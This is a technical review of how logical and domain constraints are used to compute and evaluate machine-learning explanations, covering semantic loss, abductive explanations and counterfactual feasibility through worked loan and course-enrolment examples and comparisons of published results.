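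SHACL users need to be careful about which items they count when calculating a violation rate. A shape's focus nodes may include every patient, even if the constraint only concerns those with an EGFR mutation. Dividing violations by focus nodes then gives the rate among all patients. To get the rate among patients with the mutation, the tester has to count those patients separately.

When there are several constraints, the tester also has to choose between counting explanations and counting individual checks. If 1,000 explanations are each checked against 20 constraints, and 100 explanations break one constraint each, 10% of the explanations contain a violation but only 0.5% of the checks fail. Duplicate entries can distort either count. If a graph lists the same applicant under two names, one mistake may appear as two violations.

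### Semantic loss

A violation rate treats every case as a pass or a failure, but a network's outputs are often probabilities. Xu and colleagues designed semantic loss to measure how close such outputs are to satisfying a constraint. It treats each output as a separate coin flip that comes up true with the given probability. The total probability of all the combinations that satisfy the constraint is the satisfying mass, and, up to a constant factor,

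semantic loss = −log(satisfying mass)

Take the constraint "exactly one of three outputs is true" and the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Three combinations satisfy it:

| True output | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.648 |
| Second | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.018 |
| Third | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.018 |
| Total | | 0.684 |

The satisfying mass is 0.684, so the semantic loss is about 0.38 using natural logarithms. The loss is 0 when the outputs definitely satisfy the constraint, for example when they are 1, 0 and 0. Because the constraint concerns only the number of true outputs, the loss can be 0 even when the wrong output is true.

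Semantic loss depends on what a constraint means, not how it is written, so logically equivalent formulas always give the same loss. Xu and colleagues contrast this with methods based on fuzzy logic, which replace "and" and "or" with arithmetic on degrees of truth. They tried two reasonable ways of writing the exactly-one constraint in fuzzy logic. One always gave a value of 1 and the other stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither was useful for training.

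A higher satisfying mass doesn't always mean that the final answer obeys the constraint. Suppose the constraint requires exactly one output to be true, and a program counts every output above 0.5 as true. The probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 then satisfy the constraint with a mass of 0.408, while 0.6, 0.6 and 0 violate it with a mass of 0.48. The average semantic loss therefore can't replace the violation rate.

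Listing every combination takes too long for complex constraints. Xu and colleagues instead convert the constraint into a circuit, so the time to calculate the loss grows only in proportion to the circuit's size. Some constraints can be very hard to convert.

The same calculation could score an explanation that assigns probabilities. If an explainer gives each link in a graph a probability of belonging to the explanation, the satisfying mass for "the chosen links form a path" is the chance that links selected at random with those probabilities form a path. Xu and colleagues applied the measure only to the network's outputs.

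### Why training with the penalty guarantees nothing

To train a network with semantic loss, Xu and colleagues add it to the usual loss:

total loss = usual loss + w × semantic loss

The weight w determines how much the constraint matters. Training lowers the total, so it can leave some violations in place if removing them would increase the usual loss by more than it reduces the weighted penalty. Training also uses only the training examples, so a network that satisfies the constraint on all of them may still break it on new inputs. *Output-Constrained Regression Trees* (2024) makes this last point about machine learning in general, and argues that decision trees with suitable training algorithms could avoid the problem.

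Xu and colleagues' experiments show how large the remaining gap can be. In one task, a network had to find the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with some links missing, and the constraint required a valid path between those points. In the other, a network had to predict how people would rank four types of sushi from their ranking of six others, and the constraint required a valid ranking.

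| Task | Training | Outputs that satisfy the constraint | Outputs that are entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | Without semantic loss | 6.99% | 5.62% |
| Grid paths | With semantic loss | 69.89% | 28.51% |
| Sushi rankings | Without semantic loss | 2.72% | 1.01% |
| Sushi rankings | With semantic loss | 55.28% | 13.59% |

The penalty helped a great deal on both tasks, but about 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings still broke the constraint, so outputs need to be checked even after training with the penalty. Xu and colleagues chose very difficult constraints and simple networks, so these rates don't predict what would happen in other applications. About 41% of the paths satisfied the constraint but were not the right answer.

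### What the studies checked

Studies that combine explanations with constraints often use the constraints to check something other than the explanations. *InterpretME* (Chudasama, Purohit and colleagues) describes a tool that stores a model's predictions, LIME attributions and the results of SHACL checks in one knowledge graph. A doctor can look up which features LIME scored as important for a patient and whether the patient's record satisfies the medical constraints. But the SHACL checks apply to the input data, so a violation suggests that the record may be wrong and doesn't show whether the attribution is correct.

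*VISE* checks the constraints against recorded facts and predicted links. Purohit and colleagues use the results to add negative facts to the graph, so the model can learn which links shouldn't exist. In *Toward Interpretable Hybrid AI*, Chudasama, Huang and colleagues (2025) include this method in a larger system for lung cancer care. They report that it improves predictions, but this doesn't show that the explanations satisfy the constraints.

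Purohit and colleagues explain a Nivolumab prediction for one patient with two facts, that the cancer is at stage IIIA and that the patient smokes. Both facts are also true of Patient 2. If the same facts explained Patient 2's prediction, the explanation would pass a check against the record, but the prediction would break the EGFR constraint.

*ConstrainTree* (Rohde and Vidal, 2025) comes closer to checking an explanation. It tests a model's predictions against user-defined constraints, using a knowledge graph for context about each entity. The method works with any type of predictive model. For a decision tree, it also summarises the results and displays them in a form that matches the tree. Suppose a constraint rules out Nivolumab for patients with the EGFR mutation, but one branch recommends it for 40 patients, 8 of whom have the mutation. Showing the 8 violations at that branch would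 suggest that its conditions should take the mutation into account.

The violations are still in the predictions for those 8 patients, not in the branch's conditions, which may all be true of the patients. If the tree is a surrogate for a neural network, the tester also has to measure the tree's fidelity before attributing the violations to the network. The evaluation of *ConstrainTree* suggests that the framework is efficient, which is useful for large graphs, but it doesn't show how often explanations break constraints.

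| Study | What the constraints or reference facts apply to | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Outputs of networks trained with semantic loss | 30% for paths, 45% for rankings |
| Haskins and Adams | Text that a language model produced, as an output | Measures how well the system detects hallucinations instead |
| Rohde and Vidal | Predictions | Evaluates efficiency instead |
| Asael and colleagues | Counterfactual explanations from DiCE | 55.9% to 100%, depending on the dataset |

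Only Asael and colleagues give a violation rate for explanations, and their figures don't show how often each constraint could have applied. Their figures also aren't directly comparable with those of Xu and colleagues, because one study checked changed inputs and the other checked outputs.

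## How do constraints change which features suffice for a prediction?

A program can use constraints to compute an explanation as well as to check a finished one. The constraints then determine which inputs the explanation has to cover. An explanation that must hold for every combination of feature values often needs more conditions than one that must hold only for combinations an applicant could have.

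### Explanations that guarantee a prediction

An abductive explanation is a set of the input's feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are, and that contains nothing unnecessary. Suppose x is the input, f(x) is the network's decision and S is a set of features. S is an abductive explanation if

for every input y that agrees with x on S, f(y) = f(x)

and this stops being true when any feature is removed from S. Another explanation of the same decision may still have fewer features.

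Suppose the three-feature loan network refuses everyone with a score above 0.5. Our applicant has a large debt, a short work history and a rented home. The debt alone and the work history alone are then both abductive explanations for the refusal, because either one keeps the score at 0.9 or higher whatever the other two features are. An abductive explanation has to hold for every possible change to the other features, whereas the sufficiency metric described earlier gives a graded value based on one changed input.

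To find an abductive explanation, a program starts with all the features and tries dropping them one at a time. After each drop, a solver searches for a counterexample, which is an input that has the same values for the remaining features but gets a different decision. If the solver finds one, the program puts the feature back.

The constrained version changes one phrase in the definition:

for every input y that *satisfies the constraints* and agrees with x on S, f(y) = f(x)

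With constraints, only feasible inputs count as counterexamples, so the program can often drop more features. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) proves that constraints never lengthen the shortest explanation for yes-or-no classifiers. Any set of features that is sufficient for all inputs is also sufficient for the feasible ones, so every ordinary abductive explanation contains a constrained one, which may be the same set. A constrained explanation still guarantees the prediction for every feasible input that shares its feature values, but not for infeasible inputs.

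### The student-enrolment example

Gorji and Rubin illustrate this with a company whose classifier decides which computer science graduates to shortlist for an interview. The features are whether the student took logic (L), knowledge representation (K), probability (P) and artificial intelligence (A). The classifier shortlists students who took

- L and K,
- K and P, or
- P and A but not L.

The university has three enrolment rules. Students must take P or L, A requires P, and K requires A or L. These rules allow nine of the 16 possible combinations of courses, and the classifier shortlists five of the nine.

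| Courses taken | Explanations without constraints | Explanations with constraints |
|---|---|---|
| P, A | {no L, P, A} | {no L, A} |
| K, P, A | {no L, P, A} or {K, P} | {no L, A} or {K} |
| L, K | {L, K} | {K} |
| L, K, P | {L, K} or {K, P} | {K} |
| L, K, P, A | {L, K} or {K, P} | {K} |

For the student in the first row, the constraints make P redundant. Without them, the explanation must include P because the classifier would reject a student who took only A, or only A and K. Neither student can exist, because A requires P. The rule that students must take P or L would also make P redundant by itself, since anyone who skipped L must have taken P.

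In the other rows, K alone becomes enough. The classifier would reject a student with K only if they took neither L nor P, and the rules don't allow that combination. Every real student with K therefore meets the first or second condition for shortlisting.

The shorter explanations can be wrong about a faulty record. If a clerk forgets to enter P for a student who took P and A, the record shows A without L, and {no L, A} implies that the classifier will shortlist the student, but it will reject the record.

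The program must also exclude impossible students from the search instead of counting them as rejected. Gorji and Rubin note that counting them as rejected produces the longest explanations, although it seems natural. For the student who took L and K, the explanation would grow to {L, K, no A}, because the impossible student with L, K and A but no P would be a counterexample to {L, K}.

### Short explanations and general ones

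A shorter explanation can apply to fewer cases. Gorji and Rubin also explained a decision tree that predicts how patients recover from head injuries. The data have a yes-or-no feature for each of seven age groups, with the constraint that exactly one is true. For one patient, the explanation without constraints had four conditions, two of which were that the patient was not in age group 6 or 7. With the constraint, a three-condition explanation also works. It replaces those two conditions with "the patient is in age group 1", so it covers only one age group instead of five. Gorji and Rubin report both explanations because choosing between them requires a preference for brevity or generality.

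Constraints can also increase the number of explanations. Another of Gorji and Rubin's decision trees classified a tic-tac-toe board with three Xs along the top row as a win for X. This decision had eight explanations without constraints, 11 with the rule that no square holds both an X and an O, and 46 when the players also had to take turns. One of the 46 contains no Xs, only three particular blank squares and an O in the bottom right square. O can't have completed a line on such a board, so if the game is over and isn't a draw, X must have won. This explanation is logically valid, but it leaves out the row of Xs that won the game.

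### Valid explanations that name an unused feature

*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that a constrained explanation can name a feature that the classifier ignores. In a loan version of the paper's abstract example, a network approves everyone who has never missed a payment and ignores everything else. Someone without a credit account can't have missed a payment, so "no credit account" is a valid constrained explanation of such an applicant's approval, even though the network doesn't use that feature.

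There can be a huge number of these superfluous explanations. Suppose a classifier uses only one feature, and the constraints make that feature true exactly when at least ten of 20 other features are true. If all 21 features are true, any ten of the other 20 form a valid explanation, even though the classifier uses none of them. There are 184,756 such explanations.

To solve this, Cooper and Amgoud compare the feasible inputs each explanation covers. "Never missed a payment" covers applicants with and without accounts, while "no credit account" covers only some of the same people, so Cooper and Amgoud discard the second explanation. If several of the remaining explanations cover the same inputs, they keep one. They call the result a preferred coverage-based explanation.

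The table compares three types of explanation on seven properties: ordinary constrained explanations, preferred coverage-based explanations, and a version of the preferred kind that checks only a sample of inputs.

| Property | Requirement | Constrained | Preferred | Preferred, from a sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Every decision has an explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
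| Irreducibility | No explanation contains an unnecessary condition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coherence | Explanations of different decisions never fit the same feasible input | Yes | Yes | No |
| Consistency | Every explanation satisfies the constraints | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independence | No explanation of a decision implies another one unless the two are equivalent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Non-equivalence | No two explanations of a decision cover the same feasible inputs | No | Yes | Yes |

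Cooper and Amgoud illustrate coherence with animals. If a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs, then the two explanations conflict over the platypus, which does both.

Consistency is the property closest to the checks in the previous section, but all 11 types of explanation in Cooper and Amgoud's comparison satisfy it. An abductive explanation only repeats values from the input, so it satisfies the constraints whenever the input does. The violation rate would be zero for every method and wouldn't show that "no credit account" is superfluous. Independence does show this, because "no credit account" implies "never missed a payment" but not the reverse.

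Even a preferred explanation can name a feature that the network does not use. Suppose a network refuses anyone who has missed a loan payment or a card payment. The application form also has a field for "any missed payment", which the network does not use. This field covers more refused applicants than either of the other two, so it is the only preferred explanation. It correctly predicts who will be refused, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know which fields the network uses. Conditional Shapley values have the same drawback.

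### Extracting the rules from data

Many datasets come without written constraints, so Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, extract rules from the data. Their program removes the column the classifier predicts, then treats each value of each remaining feature in turn as the value to predict. A solver looks for short rules that predict this value with no exceptions in the training data. One rule from a sample of census records is "IF relationship is husband THEN status is married".

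They tested this on 24 public datasets. They divided numerical features into four, five or six intervals, creating 62 versions of the data. The program found an average of about 2,100 rules per version and finished within 30 seconds for 59 of the 62. They then explained three kinds of classifier: decision lists (ordered if-then rules), boosted trees (small decision trees whose outputs are added together) and binarized neural networks (networks whose weights and internal signals take only two values).

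Explanations became shorter for all three. The table shows the average size of the smallest abductive explanation for the neural networks on four datasets.

| Dataset | Features | Size without rules | Size with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 65 | 7.51 | 3.00 |
| Compas | 16 | 4.40 | 2.79 |
| Lending | 35 | 4.36 | 2.49 |
| Recidivism | 29 | 7.01 | 4.01 |

The rules had less effect on running time. The average time per explanation fell from 196 to 152 milliseconds for the neural networks and from 2 to 1 for the decision lists, but rose from 80 to 82 for the boosted trees. An extended version of the paper reports a significant improvement for all three classifiers, but Yu and colleagues claim a clear gain only for decision lists in the version published in 2023. That narrower claim fits the averages better.

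By contrast, constraints tend to make explanations of how to change a decision longer, because the changed input also has to be feasible.

### How the rules affect tests of LIME, SHAP and Anchor

Yu and colleagues also used the rules to test explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchor, a method that looks for conditions under which the prediction probably stays the same. They turned each LIME or SHAP attribution into a set of features by keeping those that supported the decision. An explanation counted as correct if its features guaranteed the prediction. These are the results for the neural networks:

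| Method | Correct without rules | Correct with rules |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 8.2% | 47.9% |
| SHAP | 58.9% | 95.0% |
| Anchor | 6.6% | 70.1% |

Both columns cover the same explanations and networks. The percentages rose because the rules excluded many counterexamples. Yu and colleagues argue that the second column is more realistic, provided the rules are true. Adding a rule can never lower these percentages, because it can only remove counterexamples. A false rule could therefore make an explanation method look better than it is.

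The test also favours long explanations, since a set with more features is more likely to guarantee the prediction. Most of the correct explanations from all three methods contained unnecessary features. SHAP's lead may therefore partly reflect longer explanations. The test is also stricter than Anchor's own criterion, because Anchor is designed only to make the prediction highly probable, while a single counterexample makes an explanation fail the test.

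### When an extracted rule is false

An extracted rule may hold in the training data only because the exceptions are missing. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a decision list predicts a high income for anyone who is married and, among the rest, a low income for men who are not husbands. For a separated man whose relationship is recorded as "not in family", the explanation must include his sex, relationship and marital status. In the example's six records, every man who is "not in family" is separated. When the program uses this pattern as a rule, it drops marital status from the explanation.

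The rule is false for men in general, but only some exceptions make the shorter explanation wrong. A man who has never married breaks the rule, but the decision list still predicts a low income for him, so the shorter explanation remains correct. A married man living apart from his family also breaks the rule, but the decision list predicts a high income for him, while the shorter explanation implies a low one.

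The average rule was 99.08% accurate on records that the program had not used to find the rules. With about 2,100 rules, this implies roughly 19 broken rules per new record on average. The estimate is rough because it combines averages from different datasets, and a few unusual records may account for most of the violations. Still, a low error rate for each rule doesn't ensure that a new record obeys all of them.

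The problem is more serious if the record being explained breaks a rule. No feasible input then matches the whole record, so no counterexamples exist and the full record would count as guaranteeing any decision. Yu and colleagues assume in their proofs that the record obeys the rules, so a program should check this first.

Yu and colleagues recommend testing the rules on separate data and discarding those that aren't accurate enough. Their program can also find which rules an explanation depends on by removing them one at a time and keeping any that the guarantee fails without. A subject expert can then review a few relevant rules instead of thousands.

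### How far exact methods reach

Exact explanations are hard to compute because the solver has to rule out every possible counterexample. With 65 yes-or-no features, there are about 3.7 × 10^19 possible inputs. According to Cooper and Amgoud, checking whether a set of features guarantees a prediction is co-NP-complete. One counterexample is enough to reject the set, but no known method can always confirm quickly that none exists.

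Checking a coverage-based explanation is thought to be harder still. The problem is Π₂ᴾ-complete, because the program has to rule out every explanation with greater coverage, and checking each one requires a separate search for counterexamples. The preferred explanations, which satisfy all seven properties, are therefore also among the hardest to compute.

Checking only a sample of inputs takes much less computation and works even when nobody can write the network as a formula. With m records and n features, finding an abductive explanation takes time proportional to mn², and finding a coverage-based one takes time proportional to m²n². But the guarantee covers only the sample. Suppose a network approves anyone who has both a high income and a long work history, and everyone in the sample with a high income also has a long work history. "High income" alone then looks sufficient, but it isn't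 enough for a new applicant with a short work history. This is why the sample-based version in the table fails coherence.

Yu and colleagues' exact explanations took a fraction of a second to compute, partly because their neural networks were tiny. The largest had layers of 64, 32, 24 and 2 units. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) write that formal methods are still hard to scale to state-of-the-art networks because constraint solving takes so much computation. They add that these methods have so far used low-level features such as pixels, which have little meaning to people when taken individually.

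They instead explain an image classification with concepts such as "harbour" or "forest". They split a vision network into an encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a head, which turns that list into an answer. They use CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to represent each concept as a direction in the space of these lists. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the answer no matter which of the other concepts are erased. For example, "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the answer "ship" for some images.

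With a vocabulary of 300 concepts, fully checking a two-concept explanation would require testing 2^298 combinations, or about 5 × 10^89. Canizales and colleagues reduce this to a single run of the network's head by assuming that if the network gives its original answer with some concepts erased, restoring any of them won't change that answer. They report evidence for this assumption, but not a proof. If "harbour" alone gave "ship" but "harbour" and "crane" together gave "truck", the single run would wrongly indicate that "harbour" is sufficient.

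This approach worked on CLIP itself and on two image networks, ResNet18 and VGG19, which are far larger than the networks Yu and colleagues explained. But one search procedure considered at most two concepts per explanation, another stopped after 250 rounds, and every run had a ten-hour limit. In each of the four cases that Canizales and colleagues analyse most closely, at least one way of erasing concepts let five or fewer explanations cover all the images.

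The results depended on how the program erased concepts, much as deletion metrics depend on the baseline. For images that ResNet18 correctly classified as cars, the same search found an average of about 43 abductive explanations per image with one erasure method, 32 with another and none with a third. On VGG19, the second method often changed the network's answer before it erased anything, so Canizales and colleagues didn't use it there.

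The guarantee is also narrower than in the loan and enrolment examples, because it covers only versions of one image's internal representation with different concepts erased, not all possible images. Some explanations included strange concepts, such as "sausage" for why CLIP recognised ships. The network may be relying on irrelevant information, but errors in representing the concepts could also produce these results. Canizales and colleagues suspect that the translation between VGG19's internal representation and CLIP's may cause VGG19's less plausible explanations.

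Their definition doesn't constrain which concepts can occur together, so the program may erase "sea" from an image while keeping "harbour". Excluding unrealistic combinations could shorten the explanations, as it did for the students, but someone would first have to write reliable rules about what can appear together in a picture.

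## How are counterfactual explanations scored for obeying constraints?

A tester can run the network once on a counterfactual explanation's changed input to check whether the decision changes. Researchers separately score whether a real applicant could ever match that input.

### What the scores measure

*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a library for comparing counterfactual methods, lists the properties that researchers want from a counterfactual. The table groups these properties and adds constraint feasibility.

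| Score | What the tester measures | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Share of counterfactuals that get the desired answer from the network | The network |
| Distance | Size of the change, or the number of features changed | The two inputs and the tester's units |
| Closeness to the data | How common similar records are | The dataset |
| Actionability | Whether the changes involve only features that the person can change | The person |
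| Constraint feasibility | Share of counterfactuals that satisfy the stated constraints | The world, as the constraints describe it |

Only validity measures the network's behavior. It is a narrow test of faithfulness because it checks the network's output for one changed input, not for nearby inputs.

Distance depends on how the tester compares a change in one feature with a change in another. Asael and colleagues use a common formula:

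distance = number of changed categories + sum of |change| / MAD

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of a feature's values from their median. Dividing a feature's change by the feature's MAD makes a four-year change in age count for less when ages in the dataset vary widely.

### Three counterfactuals for one applicant

Suppose a loan network uses only age and whether the applicant has a degree (1 or 0), and approves anyone with a score of at least 0:

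score = 4·degree − 0.5·(age − 35) − 2

An applicant aged 35 without a degree scores −2, so the network rejects the application. The MAD of age is 10 years. The two constraints are that age cannot fall and that gaining a degree takes at least three years.

| Counterfactual | Score | Valid? | Distance | Age doesn't fall | Degree takes three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: aged 31, no degree | 0 | Yes | 0.4 | Violated | Doesn't apply |
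| B: aged 35, degree | 2 | Yes | 1.0 | Satisfied | Violated |
| C: aged 38, degree | 0.5 | Yes | 1.3 | Satisfied | Satisfied |

All three are valid, but only C is feasible. A method that minimises distance would return A, and one that also forbids lower ages would return B. If the MAD of age were 3 years instead of 10, the distances for A, B and C would be 1.33, 1 and 2, so B would be the nearest even without the rule about age.

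Closeness to the data wouldn't reveal the problem, because 31-year-olds without degrees and 35-year-old graduates are both common.

### Single features, relations and causes

The rule that age cannot fall concerns a single feature, and the rule about degrees relates two. Asael and colleagues also use rules that compare a counterfactual with other records. For example, a home with more bedrooms and more bathrooms than another of the same type can't have less floor space.

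Many testers forbid any change to age, but freezing one feature can't replace a rule about how features relate to each other. In the example, this would accept B, which is impossible, and reject C, the only feasible option.

Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, argue that feasibility is a causal question that can't be answered from data alone. For example, a dataset that includes many people of the applicant's age with a Master's degree doesn't show that getting one takes time. They distinguish global feasibility, which applies to everyone, from local feasibility, which also depends on the user. Moving to another city may be possible in general but not for somebody with family ties.

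Their causal constraints compare a feature with the value that its causes predict:

causal distance for a feature = distance between its value in the counterfactual and the value predicted from its causes in the counterfactual

Suppose people save, on average, 20% of the income they have left after rent. An applicant has an income of $40,000, rent of $15,000 and savings of $5,000. A counterfactual lowers the rent to $10,000 and leaves the savings unchanged. The ordinary distance for savings is 0, but the causal model predicts savings of $6,000 at the lower rent, so the causal distance is $1,000. The tester needs to know how the features affect one another to use this measure. Mahajan and colleagues allow for partial knowledge by using ordinary distance for features whose causes are unknown.

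### The first experiments

Mahajan and colleagues compared their methods with CEM, which tries to keep its counterfactuals close to the data. Nearly all the counterfactuals from every method were valid, but CEM's feasibility score was 0 on a small artificial dataset and about 40% on both a grape-growing dataset and the Adult census records. The researchers deliberately made the Adult test hard by selecting records in which high incomes went with lower ages. On the grape data, the methods with better feasibility scores also made larger changes to the input.

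In one example, an unmarried 41-year-old man had some college education. CEM proposed a Master's degree at 41, or even at 40. One of the new methods proposed a Master's degree at 46, which satisfies the rule about age and education, but it also changed his race from "Other" to "White" and his marital status from single to married. The feasibility score didn't count the change of race because no constraint covered it.

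If nobody can write the constraints down, a method can learn them from examples people have labelled as feasible or infeasible. When Mahajan and colleagues gave their version 100 labelled examples, nearly 80% of its counterfactuals obeyed the rule that age cannot decrease.

*CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that compares 11 methods on a standard set of measures, including one for constraint violations. The newer library by Furman and colleagues covers 14 methods and 18 datasets. It records which features may change but scores only validity, proximity, sparsity and closeness to the data, so a method could do well on all four with counterfactuals like B. Furman and colleagues also warn that earlier studies used different data splits, networks and definitions, so some of the reported differences between methods may come from the set-up.

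### What obeying constraints costs

*FCx* compares about ten methods on four datasets. These are some of its results on Folktables, a large set of US census records:

| Method | Valid | Age doesn't fall | More education requires higher age |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACE | 100% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| C-CHVAE | 100% | 27.1% | 28.4% |
| CEILS | 24.4% | 59.0% | 61.5% |
| Mahajan and colleagues' method | 100% | 81.3% | 68.0% |
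| FCx | 100% | 91.0% | 84.3% |

FACE has perfect validity and chooses its counterfactuals from existing records, yet about 96% of them lower the person's age. This supports the argument that being close to the data doesn't make a change feasible. The last column can exceed the one before it because the rule as written in *FCx* doesn't restrict someone whose education falls, whereas Mahajan and colleagues count any fall in education as infeasible.

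Between 9% and 16% of FCx's counterfactuals in this table break the rule, although its abstract describes the method as guaranteeing feasibility. Violations remain because FCx enforces the constraints only through penalties during training.

The table leaves out DiCE, whose reported feasibility of 8.0% for the age rule is doubtful. That figure would mean that 92% of its counterfactuals lowered the age. Adding those age changes to the reported average of 1.48 changed categories would give at least 2.4 changed features per counterfactual, but the reported average is 1.53.

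A method can rule out violations by searching only among changes that satisfy the constraints. Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, did this for five features of the Adult records. Their rules fix age and sex, allow education to move by one level, limit changes of occupation to a list, and let weekly hours change by at most ten. They tested 1,000 people and measured validity as the share for whom a method found a counterfactual that changed the prediction.

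| Method | Validity | Satisfies the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | 24.0% | 100% |
| VCNet-style | 32.5% | 45.2% |
| DiCE | 74.2% | 4.2% |
| Random search | 77.8% | 2.7% |

PACE gave 76% of the people no explanation, but multiplying the two columns suggests that it still gave more people a valid and feasible counterfactual than DiCE did (24% compared with about 3%). The VCNet-style method is the researchers' own simplified version of VCNet, so its row is weak evidence of how the original performs.

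The constraints account for most of the difference. In a separate test on 200 people, random search limited to the same allowed changes found a counterfactual for 29.5% of them, the same share as PACE. When Iakovets and colleagues loosened the rules, the average number of allowed records per person rose from 57 to 925, and the share of people with a counterfactual rose from 24% to 83%. The loss of validity therefore depends heavily on how strict the rules are.

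It also matters whether the rules are right. PACE fixes age but lets people move from a Bachelor's to a Master's degree, so it can propose counterfactuals like B but never one like C. It even lets people go from a Master's back to a Bachelor's. Its score of 100% means only that its counterfactuals obey its own rules. Some of these counterfactuals would fail the rule that Mahajan and colleagues used.

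Asael and colleagues instead repair counterfactuals that violate constraints. DiCE proposes a changed record, a solver moves it to the nearest record that satisfies every constraint, and the program runs the network on the repaired record. If that record no longer gets the desired answer, DiCE starts again from it. In one example, the network valued a 679-square-foot, one-bedroom Manhattan flat at under $1 million, and DiCE enlarged it to 1,750 square feet to raise the value. Comparison with other flats limited the size to 704 square feet, and the predicted value fell below $1 million again.

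No constraint violations remained after the repairs. Compared with DiCE alone, the repairs increased the counterfactuals' distance from the original records by less than 10% on two datasets and by up to about 31% on a third. On New York housing they reduced it by 36% to 45%, because DiCE had made larger changes than necessary. The method took between 1.1 and 10.5 times as long as DiCE. These results are averages over only ten records per dataset. On the census data, the researchers used a random 200 of the 2,566 rules that their software had found, so the repaired counterfactuals may still break some of the others.

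They also tested four methods from the CARLA library that take the distribution of the data into account. On the Adult records, every counterfactual they checked from these methods broke at least one rule, and the average number of broken rules was between 3.5 and 4.1. One of their figures for DiCE looks wrong. They report that 97.1% of its housing counterfactuals broke a rule, but that the average was only 0.71 broken rules per counterfactual. If both figures cover the same counterfactuals, an average of 0.71 means that at most 71% could have broken a rule.

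### Stating and solving constraints with REASONX

*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) is a tool for decision trees that lets users write their own constraints and combine them into queries. Each path through a tree is a list of conditions, which the tool treats as linear constraints. These are equations or inequalities in which features can be multiplied by fixed numbers and added together, but not multiplied by each other. For example, "debt is at most half of income" is a linear constraint.

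If F is the refused applicant and C is the counterfactual, the rules from the loan example are

C.age ≥ F.age

C.age ≥ F.age + 3·(C.degree − F.degree)

The second rule adds three years only when C has a degree and F doesn't. The tool then finds the nearest counterfactual in four steps:

1. It collects the tree's paths to "refuse" for F and its paths to "approve" for C.
2. It combines each pair of paths with the applicant's values and the user's constraints.
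3. It discards combinations that no values can satisfy.
4. It minimises the distance between F and C in each remaining combination, and reports the conditions on C.

Without the fourth step, the answer is a region instead of a single record. The user can add or remove a constraint and run the query again. The user can also describe the refused applicant only partly, for example as anyone aged 30 or over, so one query can cover a group.

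The user must first fit a surrogate tree to explain a neural network, and State and colleagues stress that the answers depend on the tree's fidelity. Suppose the surrogate for our loan network approves graduates up to age 42 and everyone else up to 31. The network has the same limit for non-graduates but approves graduates only up to 39. The two therefore disagree only about graduates aged 40 to 42, and the surrogate's fidelity could be very high.

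For the 35-year-old applicant, REASONX would return "a degree and an age from 38 to 42". The nearest record, a graduate aged 38, is valid for the network, but those aged 40 to 42 are not. For a 37-year-old without a degree, the nearest feasible answer on the tree is a degree at 40, but the network would reject that record, and no feasible change to these two features would get the applicant approved. A tester should therefore run the network on every counterfactual from a surrogate, and on several records from any region. Even a surrogate with high average fidelity can give invalid counterfactuals, because minimising the distance often places the answer close to the tree's decision boundary, where a small difference between the tree and the network can make it invalid.

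### Valid counterfactuals that misrepresent what the network has learnt

Even a counterfactual that is valid on the network and looks realistic can mislead people about what the network has learnt. Suppose a network recognises a handwritten 7 mainly by a few bright pixels in one corner. A separate model trained on real handwriting changes a picture of a 9 into a neat 7, and the network happens to classify the result as a 7. People who see it will probably conclude that the network has learnt the shape of a 7, but the shape came from the handwriting model.

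A validity check can't detect this, because the network does give the desired answer. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer and colleagues (2023) therefore propose a stricter test, calling a counterfactual faithful if it looks like a draw from the distribution of inputs that the network itself associates with the desired answer.

To estimate that distribution, they use the network's raw score for the desired answer, before it is converted into a probability. A program starts from an input and repeatedly changes it to raise this score, adding random noise at each step. Many runs produce a sample of inputs that shows what the network has learnt about the answer. The closer a counterfactual is to this sample, the more faithful it is considered. In the example, the sample would consist of images with a bright corner and noise elsewhere,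 so the neat 7 would score poorly for faithfulness.

This measure assesses something different from validity, as the loan network shows. Suppose ages range from 18 to 80 and the network's score serves as the raw score. The score rises as age falls and is higher with a degree, so the sample would be mostly graduates aged about 20. With the earlier distance formula and a MAD of 10 years, the average distance from the sample is about 1.5 for B, 1.8 for C and 2.1 for A. B therefore counts as the most faithful, although the network would approve all three and C is the only one the applicant could become.

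## What do constraint checks add to a faithfulness score, and where do they mislead?

A constraint check can reveal that a network breaks a rule if the explanation describes the network accurately. When an inaccurate explanation passes the check, that may only mean it sounds reasonable. A tester therefore needs both the faithfulness score and the constraint check result for the same explanation.

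### The four possible results

Suppose a loan network's score for "refuse" is

s = 0.1 + 0.5·x1 + 0.2·x2

where x1 is 1 for a large debt and x2 is 1 for a high income. The network also receives the applicant's marital status and recent credit enquiries, but ignores both. The lender's rules say that neither a high income nor being married may count towards a refusal. An applicant with a large debt and a high income is refused, and four explanations each name one factor:

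| Factor said to count towards the refusal | Faithful? | Satisfies the rules? | Where the fault may lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large debt | Yes | Yes | None found |
| High income | Yes | No | The network or the rule |
| Recent credit enquiries | No | Yes | The explanation method |
| Being married | No | No | The explanation method |

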